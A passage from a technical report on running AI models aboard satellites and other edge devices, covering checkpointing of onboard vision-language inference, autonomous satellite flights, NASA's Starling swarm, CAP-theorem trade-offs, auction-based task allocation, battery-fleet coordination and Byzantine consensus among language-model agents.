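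NAVI-Orbital may also have had unreported predecessors. Kepler Communications, which operates the largest group of graphics processors in space, told Fernholz that its satellites had several undisclosed uses, but cited agreements with partners when he asked about vision-language models. Planet Labs also flies Jetson Orin processors, but for now uses them for simpler object detection.

Prithvi, an image model that NASA sent to orbit, can help detect burn scars, but NASA describes conversation with satellites as something for the future. OODA Loop's *‘Greetings, earthlings’* reports that Starcloud-1 answered text queries with a Gemma model. The satellite used an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, so it resembles a small data centre more than an edge device.

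### Answers that take longer than the satellite allows

A satellite may switch off its computer before a model has finished an answer. *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem on two satellites, which it calls Sat-1 and Sat-2. The researchers, from Peking University and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, ran Qwen3-VL 2B, a vision-language model with two billion parameters, in orbit. On Sat-1, running the model heated the computer's housing from 45 to 55 °C in 48 seconds, and the spacecraft cut the power at 55 °C.

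Besides heat, a low battery or a transmitter that needs the energy can make the spacecraft cut power to the computer. The spacecraft also restarts the computer to clear faults. Huang and colleagues recorded restarts as often as once a minute. The model controls none of this, as in Rüb and Gerhards's layered design.

Recordings from Sat-1 show mean working periods of 36 and 42 seconds, and those from Sat-2 show 108 and 122 seconds. A typical mission takes three minutes, in which the model gets through just eight frames, or more than 32,000 tokens. If interruptions come at random, and each one forces the job to start again, the expected running time is

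time = *m* × (e^(*T*/*m*) − 1)

where *T* is the time that the job needs and *m* is the mean time between interruptions. A three-minute job would take about 8 minutes with interruptions every 108 seconds on average, but 85 minutes with one every 36 seconds. The pauses for cooling or recharging come on top of that. Regular interruptions are even worse than random ones. If the computer overheats after 48 seconds every time, a three-minute job never finishes.

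The remedy is to save progress to permanent storage, which the researchers' program, OrbitWeaver, does. The difficulty is deciding what to save. While the model reads its input, the work forms a grid, with chunks of the input along one side and the model's layers along the other. Huang and colleagues compared three places to save:

| When the program saves | Data to store | Most work lost, in token-layers |
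|---|---|---|
| After each layer, for the whole input | 14.3 GiB | Least of the three |
| After each chunk has passed through all layers | Little more than the key-value cache | About 14,300 |
| After each chunk has passed through four layers | 9.0 GiB | About 2,000 |

A token-layer is the work of passing one token through one layer. OrbitWeaver uses the last method, which loses about a seventh as much work as saving after whole chunks. It also writes less data than saving after every layer, which reduces wear on flash storage.

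Once the model starts writing its answer, OrbitWeaver saves the cache after every few tokens. Saving only the written words would take almost no space, but the model would then have to rebuild its cache, which takes more than 50 seconds. This is longer than the mean working period on Sat-1, so the model would often lose power before it could write another word.

Restart time matters for the same reason. If a job gets 30 seconds at a time on the satellite, a 5-second restart leaves 25 seconds for useful work, while a 25-second restart leaves only 5, so the job needs five times as many periods. When Huang and colleagues lengthened restarts from 5 to 25 seconds in a controlled test, jobs took up to 5.6 times as long. OrbitWeaver shortens restarts by computing whatever it can while the rest of the data loads.

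In ground tests, the researchers replayed recorded interruptions on the same kinds of Jetson board that the satellites carry. In these tests, OrbitWeaver completed every request, and on average it was 1.65 to 2.95 times as fast as three other methods of saving progress, counting only the requests that those methods finished. In orbit, it ran for 72 hours on the two satellites and resumed after repeated shutdowns, which supports the claim that the method works. OrbitWeaver is designed on the assumption that radiation doesn't corrupt the saved data.

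This is stronger evidence of sustained operation than two captures on YAM-9, but the model is no more independent. It answers requests about images, one at a time, on one computer. Two satellites with the same software are so far separate installations.

### Tests on satellite hardware

Some reports of AI on satellites describe tests on flight-type computers and are easily mistaken for reports of flights. For *Payload Operation using On-Board Vision Language Model*, Nevo and Fatkiev (2026) installed Gemma-3n, with about 3.8 billion parameters, on a Jetson Orin inside a rugged satellite computer from their company, ImageSat International. The model answered in less than two seconds, using about 15 watts. Satellites had taken the test images in orbit, but Nevo and Fatkiev do not claim in the abstract that the model ran there.

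Two seconds at 15 watts is at most 30 joules per answer, which a small satellite can supply. But the abstract doesn't give the image size, which matters greatly for a very-high-resolution camera. If Gemma-3n needed two seconds for each of the 400 tiles in a scene like Janveja and colleagues', it would take over 13 minutes and use up to 12,000 joules.

*SAT-Edge-Agent* (2026) describes a hardware-in-the-loop test, which uses real computing hardware in a test set-up on the ground. When a user sends a request about one or more images, the agent makes a small decision, which is whether to call an object detector. If it calls the detector, it stores the results as structured data. It adds a written description only if the user asked for one. Other programs can therefore use the detections without interpreting the model's prose, and an error in the description doesn't change the stored data.

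A language model could also help diagnose the satellite's own faults. Google DeepMind's *How Satlyt is building local AI for space with Gemma* describes a system that turns telemetry and software error messages into a short diagnosis with a recommended fix, so operators would no longer need to download all the logs to find out what went wrong. Tian and colleagues use a similar example to argue for local agents, but Satlyt's system advises an operator on the ground, who can reject the recommended fix.

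### AI that commands a spacecraft

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) announced in July 2026 that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard cubes. Engineers sent the network up by radio, and within one orbit it steered the satellite to its objective without human intervention. A pointing error can do more harm than a wrong caption, since the satellite may lose sunlight on its panels or contact with the ground. The network does one narrow job, and AFRL does not describe it as a language model. As Casasco's caution about control by AI alone suggests, one successful manoeuvre doesn't prove that such a controller will stay stable in every situation.

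A second flight involved planning for a group of six satellites, five of them virtual. Shield AI (2026), a defence company, announced in August that its Hivemind software, which had previously flown aircraft, had run on the real satellite, which belonged to NOVI Space and led the group. Hivemind weighed imaging tasks against the battery's charge, the direction each satellite had to point and the health of the spacecraft.

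Hivemind passed its commands to SAFE, software from another company, Sedaro, and did not make the final decision itself. SAFE uses a model of the spacecraft and its surroundings to predict what a command will do, so it could check a command before the satellite carried it out. In an earlier test, Sedaro ran its simulator on NOVI's onboard processor at more than 200 times real speed, fast enough to simulate a 95-minute orbit in less than half a minute.

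Over 24 hours, the real satellite carried out 189 commands that Hivemind had generated and SAFE had approved, or about one every eight minutes. This is far more independent than labelling images and comes close to E4, the highest ECSS level. In a second experiment, SAFE and the simulators raised the rate at which the satellite started contact through the Iridium communications network by eight percentage points.

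Shield AI's press release omits how many commands SAFE rejected, so it is hard to tell whether Hivemind planned well or the checks caught many mistakes. Virtual satellites also don't reproduce many of the difficulties of running a real group, such as faulty radios, worn batteries and cameras that drift out of alignment. The press release mentions no language model.

### Homes, phones and small boards

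A device on the ground runs a local agent, rather than a local program that calls a distant model, if it can still make decisions with the internet disconnected. HearthNet and the house that Zhan and colleagues built for security experiments would both fail this test because they rely on hosted models. A phone can pass on one request and fail on the next, as the phone in that house did when its sensor data exceeded what the local model could handle.

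The small boards from the previous section pass the test more easily. A Raspberry Pi or Jetson can run its model without a connection, but Liao and colleagues used theirs only to answer questions, not to control equipment. Without one, Dahshan and colleagues' gateway would still have its small models but would lose its cloud fallback. Amazon's Alexa researchers pruned models that choose commands for lamps and other devices, but they tested those choices on a dataset rather than in a working home.

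In these examples, the agents that control equipment rely mainly on hosted models, while local models mostly answer questions. One likely reason is that homes usually have a good connection, so developers gain less from running a weaker model locally than they would on a satellite.

### Does a fleet of language-model agents exist yet?

None of these cases is a fleet of independent language-model agents, which would need several real devices, each running its own model and choosing and carrying out actions while out of contact with people and data centres. Sat-1 and Sat-2 come closest in hardware because both are real and carry a language model, but the models only answer requests. The Shield AI flight is closest in behaviour, but it involved only one real satellite and no reported language model. NASA's four Starling spacecraft have coordinated with each other in orbit, also without a language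 model.

Loft operates 12 spacecraft and estimates that it would need 50 to 100 like YAM-9 to watch any place on Earth in real time, according to Fernholz. The company also talks of satellites working together with a marketplace of AI agents. *StarMind* (2026) proposes an architecture for sharing tasks among satellites and describes large models as a research opportunity. It also raises the question of when such a network would outperform processing on the ground. For many images that aren't urgent, sending them down to a larger model may remain the better choice.

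| Case | Hardware | Model | What it decides alone | What still needs a person, the ground or the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVI-Orbital, in orbit | Jetson AGX Orin on YAM-9 | Gemma 3 | The category and description of an image | Writing the prompt and acting on the answer |
| OrbitWeaver, in orbit | Jetson boards on two satellites | Qwen3-VL 2B | The answer to a question about images; where to resume after a shutdown | Setting the questions and using the answers |
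| ImageSat test, no flight reported | Jetson Orin in a satellite computer | Gemma-3n | The interpretation of an image | A demonstration in orbit |
| AFRL flight, in orbit | CubeSat | Neural network for steering | How to turn the satellite towards its objective | Setting the objective |
| Shield AI flight, in orbit | One NOVI satellite, with five virtual ones | Hivemind; no language model reported | Imaging, pointing and battery plans, subject to SAFE's checks | Setting goals and limits |
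| HearthNet, on home hardware | Three classes of edge device | Hosted language models | Home-control actions while connected | The cloud, for all language-model reasoning |
| Dahshan and colleagues' gateway, on a desktop computer | One desktop computer | Several small local models and a large hosted one | Whether to answer locally or ask the cloud | The cloud, for 28 percent of prompts |

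## How do devices share out work when they cannot always talk?

A satellite in low orbit can reach a ground station only while it passes within range. Four eight-minute passes a day give it 32 minutes of contact, or about 2 percent of the time. If the passes were evenly spaced, a satellite that detected smoke just after one would wait almost six hours for instructions. Radio links between satellites shorten these gaps, but they use power, and satellites in different orbits drift in and out of one another's range.

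Battery-powered sensors stay out of contact to save power. Suppose a soil sensor has a 2,400 milliamp-hour battery and a radio that draws 20 milliamps while it listens. Listening all the time would empty the battery in five days. Listening 1 percent of the time would stretch that to 500 days if nothing else drew current, but a command would have to wait until the sensor next woke up.

Operating rules can cut contact further. *Advancing Autonomy in Distributed Space Systems*, by Adams, Frank and colleagues, describes a flight rule on Starling, NASA's group of four small satellites. The rule kept the links between the satellites off during every ground contact to prevent interference.

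### Wait, or act on old information

A partition is a period in which some devices cannot exchange messages with others. In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. Gilbert and Lynch proved the conjecture in 2002 in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. The result is called the CAP theorem, after the initials of the three properties.

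Consistency here means the devices behave as if they shared one memory, so reading a value always returns the latest one written. Availability means every working device eventually answers every request. Partition tolerance means these guarantees hold even when the network loses messages.

The proof can be illustrated with two satellites that share a list of finished targets. Their link fails, and satellite A photographs target X and records it. Someone then asks satellite B whether X still needs a photograph. B has received the same messages as if A had done nothing, so it must give the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong in one of them. B can avoid the error only by not answering. During a partition, a device must therefore either wait or act on information that may be out of date.

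Clocks make this choice less severe but do not remove it. A device needs a clock to tell a lost message from a slow one. If it also knows the maximum delivery time *t*, it can send a question, wait for 2*t* plus processing time, and conclude that the link is down if no reply has arrived. Gilbert and Lynch use such timeouts in a compromise. While the links work, every device returns current data. When a timeout passes, a device returns the last value it received. Once messages have flowed again for a set time, all devices are up to date. Their version needs one central device that numbers every change and keeps resending it until all the others confirm.

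The theorem concerns shared data, so it does not restrict a device whose action doesn't depend on what the others have done since the last contact. A home battery that overheats can stop charging without contacting other devices. Four satellites that divided a region among themselves in advance can each photograph their own part.

For the remaining decisions, designers can choose separately for each kind of action. Suppose that a job cannot wait for the link to return. Let *p* be the chance that another device has already done it, *V* its value, and *D* the harm of doing it twice. Acting is better than waiting if

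(1 − *p*) × *V* > *p* × *D*

When *p* is one half, a device should take a photograph worth 9 if repeating it would waste 1 unit of battery charge, but it should not water seedlings if watering is worth 2 and a second watering would do damage worth 10. The choice is harder for a door lock when the owner may have cancelled a guest's code during the partition, because the lock could either admit someone who should stay out or shut out someone who should come in. The owner has to decide beforehand which risk to accept, since software on the lock cannot supply the missing message.

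### Sharing out work by bidding

The simplest way to share out tasks is to have one device collect every device's estimates and assign the work, but this fails when that device is out of reach. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents two algorithms that let devices auction tasks among themselves without a central auctioneer.

In the version for one task per device, each device keeps a list of the highest bid so far for every task and which device made it. It bids on the best task it can still win, then swaps lists with its neighbours and keeps the higher bid for each task. A device that finds it has been outbid gives up the task and bids on another. The auction ends when the lists stop changing. No device needs to know how the others arrived at their bids.

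Suppose satellites A and B can each photograph one of two targets, X and Y. After allowing for cloud, viewing angle and battery charge, A scores X at 9 and Y at 7, and B scores X at 8 and Y at 3.

| Arrangement | A takes | B takes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bid first | X, worth 9 | Y, worth 3 | 12 |
| Best split | Y, worth 7 | X, worth 8 | 15 |
| Link cut, each takes its favourite | X, worth 9 | X, adding nothing | 9 |

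In the first round, A and B both bid on X. When they swap lists, B sees that A's bid of 9 beats its own bid of 8, so it gives up X and bids 3 on Y. After one more exchange, their lists match, and the winning bids total 12.

The auction misses the best split because the bids don't include how much each satellite would lose by switching targets. A would lose 2 by taking Y instead of X, while B would lose 5. If the satellites bid these differences instead, B would win X and the total would be 15. With more targets, a rising price can achieve the same result. As the price of X rises, A switches to Y once the price passes 2, while B would stay until 5. But each price step requires another exchange of messages, and the satellites have few chances to communicate.

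When each device takes one task, highest-bid-first always reaches at least half of the best possible total. Each award uses up one device and one task, so it can rule out at most two pairings from the best split. Neither pairing can be worth more than the award, or it would have been chosen first. The result is close to this minimum if A values the first target at 10 and the second at 9, while B values them at 9 and 0. The auction then yields 10, while the best split yields 18. Choi and colleagues also prove a worst-case guarantee for their algorithms, under certain conditions on how devices score tasks.

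With the link cut, both satellites photograph X, neither photographs Y, and the total falls to 9. It would be better for each satellite to pick a target at random, since the four equally likely outcomes are worth 9, 7, 12 and 15, an average of 10.75. A rule agreed in advance is better still. If A always takes the more northerly target when the link is cut and B the more southerly, they get either 12 or 15, depending on where X and Y lie.

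### Auctions for whole schedules

A satellite can usually take on several tasks, and the value of each depends on the others because turning the camera takes time. Choi and colleagues' more general method, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, therefore lets each device bid on a series of tasks. *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026) applies it to satellites that keep a catalogue of nearby objects, and describes two alternating phases.

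In the first phase, each satellite adds tasks one at a time to its planned path, up to a fixed maximum, without exchanging messages, so the plans usually overlap. In the second phase, pairs of satellites exchange messages and apply fixed rules to decide whose bid to keep for each task. A satellite that loses a task also drops the tasks it added afterwards, because it scored them assuming it would also do the lost one.

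The bid for a task is the value it adds:

bid = value of the best plan with the task − value of the best plan without it

The devices are guaranteed to agree only if the value a task adds to a device's plan never grows as the plan gets longer. Some real tasks break this condition. For example, a second picture of a hillside from another angle may be worth more once the first exists, because the two together give a height map. Bids can then keep rising and falling without settling.

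*Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) runs into this problem because its scores come from an optimisation program that does not always meet the condition. It adjusts, or "warps", the bids so that the satellites still reach agreement. Even then, the usual test for when to stop the auction took so much computing time that the satellites in command could not have scheduled the coming period in time, and targets could have passed below before the auction ended.

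Auctions take longer over slow links. The highest bid must reach every device before the next-highest can be settled, so the number of rounds can grow to the number of tasks times the number of relays between the most distant devices. With 20 tasks and three relays, an auction can need up to 60 rounds, which would take up to a minute at one round per second. If the devices are satellites that can exchange messages only once per 95-minute orbit, the same auction could take about four days.

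Choi and colleagues show that their algorithms produce conflict-free assignments even when devices have different information about the situation or the connections between them change. This is an advantage over methods that need identical data everywhere, but the CAP theorem still applies. If a partition splits the fleet, each half can reach a conflict-free agreement of its own, and both agreements may include X.

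### Records that merge, and actions that do not

When the link returns, the devices have to reconcile their records. Conflict-free replicated data types do this automatically. Each device updates its own copy while disconnected, and a merging rule later gives the same result regardless of the order in which messages arrive or how often they repeat.

A set that only grows is the easiest to merge. If device A lists targets P, Q and X as finished and device B lists P, R and X, the merged list contains P, Q, R and X.

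Counting takes more care. Suppose A has taken 60 pictures and B 40, for a total of 100, when the link fails. A then takes 5 more and B takes 3. If they had stored only the total, their copies would be 105 and 103. Keeping the larger number would lose B's three new pictures, and adding the two would count the first 100 twice. So each satellite stores separate counts for A and B. A's copy is (65, 40), B's is (60, 43), and the merging rule keeps the larger number in each position. The result is (65, 43), which gives the correct total of 108 pictures.

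Deletions and changed settings are harder to merge. If the hub deletes a guest's name from a list while the lock is offline, combining the two lists brings the name back, so the devices must store deletions too, which takes up memory. If two people set the heating to different temperatures on devices that cannot reach each other, a common rule is to keep the most recent setting. That discards one person's choice, and if one device's clock runs ten minutes fast, its older setting can replace a newer one.

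No merging rule can undo a physical action. After both satellites photograph X, the merged list shows X once, even though one satellite wasted its pass. The consequences can be worse in a house. Suppose a car charger and a home battery share a circuit that can carry 7 kW, but cannot reach each other. Each treats the circuit as free and starts drawing 5 kW. The combined 10 kW trips the circuit breaker before the devices can merge their records and detect the overload.

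Devices that share a limit have to divide it before they lose contact. If a charger and a battery on a 7 kW circuit may each draw up to 3.5 kW while cut off, they cannot overload it, but half the capacity goes unused when only one of them is charging. Commands that are safe to repeat also help. If "set the valve to 40 degrees" arrives twice, the valve still ends up at 40 degrees, but a repeated "open the valve by 10 degrees" opens it too far. Numbering the commands lets a device ignore repeats, but it doesn't stop two devices from doing the same job.

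### What the Starling satellites computed and shared

NASA's Starling mission used four satellites in orbit to test coordination without a central planner. The satellites, each about the size of two stacked cereal boxes, launched in July 2023 and orbited at an altitude of about 575 kilometres. *Starling CubeSat Swarm Technology Demonstration Flight Results* (Miller, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes the mission's four experiments. Only one of them, Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy, shared out work among the satellites.

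The Starling satellites' task was to listen to GPS satellites. GPS signals pass through the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere, and a receiver that compares two frequencies can estimate how many electrons lie along the signal's path. According to Adams and Frank (2024), in *The Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy (DSA)*, a Starling satellite typically has 10 to 20 GPS satellites in view and can listen to all of them. The team limited each Starling satellite to a small number, such as four, so that it would have to choose which ones to listen to.

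A good choice depends on where they are. Near the equator, the features of interest are large, so the group should spread out over as many signals as possible. Near the poles, the interesting patches are small and short-lived, so several satellites should concentrate on the signals that pass through them. The program expresses this as a score:

score = α × [β × explore + (1 − β) × exploit] + (1 − α) × coverage

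The explore term grows with the distance to each chosen GPS satellite, and the exploit term grows with the electron count along the signal. The coverage term adds a fixed reward for each GPS satellite observed by enough Starling satellites, normally at least one. Operators set α and β between 0 and 1 to shift the balance.

Every second, each satellite broadcasts its own rewards and receives those of the others. It then solves the problem for the whole group and carries out only its own part of the solution. The satellites don't bid or negotiate further. If they all have the same data and the same solver, they will reach the same plan.

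### How often the satellites agreed

NASA defines satellites as being in consensus only during the seconds when every participating satellite has computed an identical plan for the whole group. Adams et al. and Miller et al. analyse the same period of about an hour and a half in March 2024.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Satellites taking part | 3 of 4 |
| Seconds with identical plans | 893 of 2,709 (33%) |
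| Of those, seconds in which the plan covered every visible GPS satellite | 689 of 893 (77%) |
| Mean time until the plans matched again | 2.04 seconds |
| Longest time until the plans matched again | 46 seconds |
| Goal for that time | 5 minutes |

The satellites therefore disagreed two thirds of the time, but the disagreements were short. The count covers fewer than half of the stretch's 5,741 seconds, presumably because of gaps in the data that reached the ground. The mean of 2.04 seconds may also slightly understate how long disagreements lasted. It would imply about 890 separate disagreements, almost one for every second of agreement, yet agreement sometimes held for several seconds in a row. The average probably includes waits of zero seconds, in which case a typical disagreement lasted somewhat longer, though still far less than five minutes.

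Adams and colleagues print the plans from one such break. For four seconds, all three satellites had the same plan, in which the second satellite listened to GPS satellites 8, 9, 14 and 21. In the fifth second, that satellite computed a new plan that passed number 8 to its neighbour. The neighbour was still using the old plan, which did not assign it number 8. If the satellites had relied on these plans alone, none would have listened to number 8 for that second. This is a milder version of the case where two satellites both photograph X, with a gap instead of a duplicate. Ten of the twelve assignments were unaffected. No data was lost, because for the test each satellite recorded all its signals and sent them down.

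GPS satellites constantly move in and out of view, at different times for different Starling satellites. Each change alters the planning problem before all the Starling satellites have received news of it. If they recomputed the plan less often, their plans would probably agree for longer, but they would react more slowly. A second of disagreement matters little when the task is listening to radio signals. In a fleet whose plans move heavy equipment, the devices would need to confirm a plan before acting on it, and so accept the delay that the CAP theorem implies.

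The fourth satellite, Starling-1, never joined this experiment because a radio fault prevented the ground team from installing the necessary software update. The other satellites could relay files to it, but files larger than about 50 kilobytes did not arrive reliably, and the update was too big. The link between the satellites was otherwise typically well above 90 percent reliable, so engineers had to switch off half of one satellite's antennas to test whether messages could take an indirect route.

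People controlled the satellites much less often than the one-second cycle suggests. Operators were originally going to follow and reconfigure the group in real time, but NASA dropped that plan after handing routine operations to the satellites' manufacturer. The software then ran on Fridays and Saturdays. The team analysed results and prepared changes on Monday and Tuesday, and the new files were uploaded on Thursday after a day of checks. NASA quotes project manager Caleb Adams as saying that the team worked out what the satellites had chosen to observe only after the experiment ended.

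In *Starling CubeSat Swarm*, Benz rates the autonomy experiment a minimum success. It was the first fully distributed autonomous operation of several spacecraft, but software overhead kept it from reducing the number of commands as much as planned. This shortfall matters more than the 33 percent because saving operators work is one of the main reasons to let satellites coordinate themselves.

### Finding neighbours and moving out of the way

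Satellites that divide up work also need to know where the others are. Starling's navigation experiment used the cameras that satellites normally use to take bearings from stars. A camera gives the direction of a neighbour but not its distance, which the software has to work out from how the direction changes over time. *Starling Formation-Flying Optical Experiment* (2024) notes that earlier flights of this kind had only one observer and one target. When several satellites shared their measurements, uncertainty about relative positions fell by more than half compared with a single observer. In the most demanding mode, the group determines its own orbits without GPS. Hardware problems stopped attempts at this in orbit, but the software worked when run on the ground with images from the flight.

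Moving the satellites without help from the ground proved harder. The manoeuvre software could change a satellite's speed by at most 0.6 metres per second in total. Its first plan, in February 2024, required 4.56 metres per second, and later plans required about 1.2. After the team changed the source of position data, the software produced plans within the limits, but a rehearsal showed that it would have sent the commands at the wrong times. Miller and colleagues report that the satellites did not carry out any onboard plan in the main mission. Operators kept them in formation with commands from the ground.

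NASA's overview, revised in March 2026, is more favourable and credits the experiment with manoeuvres executed on board the spacecraft. The revision reflects later milestones, which may explain the difference. In the mission's extension, Starling also took part in a test with SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which also manoeuvre autonomously. When two satellites are about to pass too close to each other, one has to move, and trouble can follow if both do or neither does. In the test, operators sent planned trajectories to a shared screening service, and one side could then accept responsibility for moving. In a simulated near-collision, Starling accepted responsibility, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre itself. This was the simplest form of task allocation, with one task and two candidates, and it used a shared service on the ground instead of an auction in orbit.

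### Radios that switch themselves on, and simulated fleets of sixty

The extension, called Starling 1.5+, also gave the satellites some control over when to communicate. NASA describes a 2025 test in which one satellite detected a sudden rise in electron density, switched on its radio and sent the data to the others. The group then made an observation plan together. Sending messages only when something has happened saves power, but another device has to be listening at that moment. The team also handled large files by breaking them into small pieces that spread through the group, as in torrent file sharing.

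To find out how far the approach would scale, NASA simulated satellites in orbit around the Moon that provide a service like GPS. The simulations combined virtual satellites with racks of real flight computers. In nearly 100 tests over two years, the team found that groups of up to 60 satellites were feasible.

The lunar satellites share out signal exchanges rather than observations. A satellite exchanges signals with another to improve its estimate of its own position, and the two must point antennas at each other at the same time. If each has a single antenna, the group has to split into pairs. Adams and Frank describe how each satellite can calculate in advance how much a measurement with each possible partner would reduce its uncertainty. The software then looks for the set of pairs that leaves the least uncertainty overall. Four satellites can form 6 pairs and 60 can form 1,770, so the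 number of calculations and messages grows much faster than the fleet.

In *Investigating Low-Altitude Constellations of Ad-Hoc Lunar PNT System for Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy*, Kim, Kempa and colleagues simulated 100 spacecraft at 100 kilometres, where earlier studies had used 21 at 5,500 kilometres. NASA planned a second round of tests with larger groups from 2026. In orbit, however, the software has coordinated only Starling's few satellites, and a simulation includes only the radio faults its designers thought of. A real fault can quickly change the size of a fleet, as Starling-1's broken radio showed.

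None of this involved a language model. The satellites chose signals with lp_solve, a general-purpose optimisation program, and NASA says the plans were based on decision trees and mathematical models. In the extension, the satellites could also follow predefined commands for routine maintenance and repairs.

A language model could not simply replace the optimiser, because Starling's method depends on every satellite turning the same data into the same plan, and a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Auctions tolerate this variation better because the devices need to agree only on who made the highest bid. A more promising approach would be to follow Du and Chan's template, in which the language model adjusts settings and conventional software does the rest. The model could judge how valuable a target is, perhaps from a written request, and an auction or an optimiser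 could then assign the target.

### Ten thousand batteries and one price

Devices can also interfere with each other when every link works and every message is correct. Suppose 10,000 home batteries receive the same electricity price, which drops at two in the morning. Each battery's agent picks the best hour for its own household without accounting for the others, so they all start charging at 5 kW and together raise demand by 50 MW at once. This is the same problem as the two satellites both choosing X, on a much larger scale.

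Random delays are a simple remedy. If each battery waits for a random time of up to 30 minutes, about 333 start each minute, and demand climbs by roughly 1.7 MW a minute. The number starting each minute varies by chance, typically by only about 18 either way. The agents can do this without exchanging messages, as the satellites did when they tossed coins.

A short delay makes demand rise more slowly but does not lower the peak. If each battery takes two hours to charge, all 10,000 are charging after half an hour, and demand is still 50 MW higher. The peak falls only if the starting times are spread over longer than one charge takes. If they are spread over six hours, about a third of the batteries are charging at any moment after the first two hours, which adds about 17 MW. This works only if electricity stays cheap for long enough.

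Holding devices back can create a new peak later, called a rebound. For example, 10,000 water heaters that draw 2 kW each and normally run a fifth of the time average 4 MW. If a high price keeps them all off for two hours, they fall 8 MWh behind. When the price drops, they all switch on and draw 20 MW, five times the usual demand. Of that, 4 MW covers the normal need and 16 MW makes up the shortfall, so the peak lasts half an hour. Releasing the heaters in four groups, half an hour apart, would cut the peak to about 12 MW, but the last group would go without heating for three and a half hours.

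A price based on the previous day's demand can make a fleet of batteries swing back and forth between charging hours. If all 10,000 batteries charge in one hour, the next hour looks cheaper, and the following night they all move there. If only a tenth of the batteries in the more expensive hour switch each day, 5,314 are left in the original hour after six days, and the split then stays close to even. The fleet adjusts more slowly but is much steadier. A grid company could also send different prices to different groups of batteries, which keeps them from all moving at once but charges neighbours different amounts for the same electricity.

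Every battery can measure the grid's frequency at its own connection and use it as a signal. In Europe the frequency is normally 50 hertz, and it falls slightly when demand exceeds supply. An agent could charge at full power at 50 hertz, stop at 49.8 and scale the power evenly in between. At 49.9 hertz, each battery would draw 2.5 kW, and the fleet would have cut its demand by 25 MW without exchanging messages. The response must be gradual because if every battery stopped at exactly 49.9 hertz, all 50 MW of demand would disappear at once, then return at once when the frequency recovered. An attacker who controlled the devices or the price could cause such swings deliberately.

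Random delays work only if they differ between devices. Simple random number generators start from a number called a seed, so if 10,000 batteries restart after a power cut with the same seed, they will all wait the same amount of time. Including each device's serial number in the seed prevents this. Language-model agents also need delays that differ, because identical copies given the same prompt, price and weather forecast are likely to choose the same hour. Asking the model to pick a random time is unreliable, since language models tend to favour certain numbers, but a few lines of ordinary code can choose the delay after the model has chosen the hour.

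## Can groups of small models agree, and does agreement make them right?

Some decisions have to be the same across a whole fleet. Satellites flying in formation must change orbit together or not at all, and devices on a shared circuit must work with the same limit. Consensus means that all properly working agents settle on the same value or decision. Starling's method of reaching consensus fails if the agents calculate differently, as copies of a language model may, or if a broken or hijacked device sends out false values. Computer scientists call an agent Byzantine if it may behave in any way, whether through a fault or by intent, and honest if it follows the rules.

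### Why three agents cannot tolerate one liar

In 1980, Pease, Shostak and Lamport worked out how many Byzantine agents a group can withstand. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, state the result in its usual form. A group of *N* agents, *B* of them Byzantine, can guarantee exact agreement only if

*N* ≥ 3*B* + 1

This holds when every agent can message every other one directly, messages arrive within a known time, and receivers know who sent them. A network partition breaks these conditions. To rule out trivial solutions, honest agents that all start with the same choice must also end with it. Otherwise a group that always chose "stay", whatever its agents started with, would count as agreeing.

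Suppose satellites A, B and C vote on whether to move. A votes to stay, C votes to move, and B is Byzantine. B tells A that it votes to stay and tells C that it votes to move. When A and C tell each other how B voted, C reports that B voted to move, so A can tell that B or C is lying but not which one. If C were the liar, A and B would both be honest and would both have voted to stay, so A has to stay. C has to move for the same reason, since A could be the liar. The two honest satellites therefore end up doing different things.

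Adding a fourth, honest satellite, D, solves the problem. All four announce their votes and then repeat to the others what they heard. If B told A "stay" but told C and D "move", all three honest satellites hold the same three reports about B's vote, and the majority is "move". The majority is also correct for each honest satellite's vote, because B can falsify only one of the three reports about it. A, C and D therefore have identical lists of votes and can apply the same rule to them.

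A group needs seven agents to tolerate two Byzantine ones, and ten to tolerate three. Tolerating *B* Byzantine agents also takes at least *B* + 1 rounds of messages. A silent agent counts as faulty, so a fleet of four satellites that has lost touch with one cannot tolerate another fault. If some pairs have no direct link, there must be at least 2*B* + 1 separate routes between any two agents. Four satellites in a ring that can each reach only their neighbours have two routes between any pair, and tolerating even one liar requires three. Digital signatures relax these limits because they prevent one agent from misreporting what another said.

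The theorem guarantees that a suitable procedure exists, but not that a group of language models will find one when prompted to agree.

### Groups that stall

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested agreement with a very simple task. In a simulated network, each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and no agent had a stake in which number won. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short justification, read the others' proposals, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeeded if all the honest ones held the same number and one of them had started with it.

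Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 games without any Byzantine agent, using two Qwen3 models and groups of 4, 8 and 16.

| Games without Byzantine agents | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All 600 | 41.6% |
| Model with 14 billion parameters | 67.4% |
| Model with 8 billion parameters | 15.8% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |

Ordinary software solves the same task in one round if every agent adopts the lowest number it receives. When the language models failed, they usually ran out of time and rarely settled on a wrong value. Adding a warning to the prompt that Byzantine agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent of games, even though every agent was honest in both cases.

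Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones. Even one made agreement collapse, again mostly through stalls. The group was within the 3*B* + 1 limit with up to three Byzantine agents. These agents were also weaker than the theorem allows, because they had to send everyone the same message and so could not use B's trick of telling A and C different things.

A stall is less dangerous than agreement on a wrong value, but it still wastes time and energy. An agent that writes 100 tokens per round would need more than ten minutes for 50 rounds at the 8 tokens a second that Liao and colleagues measured on a Raspberry Pi. A fleet therefore needs a deadline and a default action, such as staying in the present orbit. All devices have to apply the default at the same moment, so they have to agree on the timing in advance.

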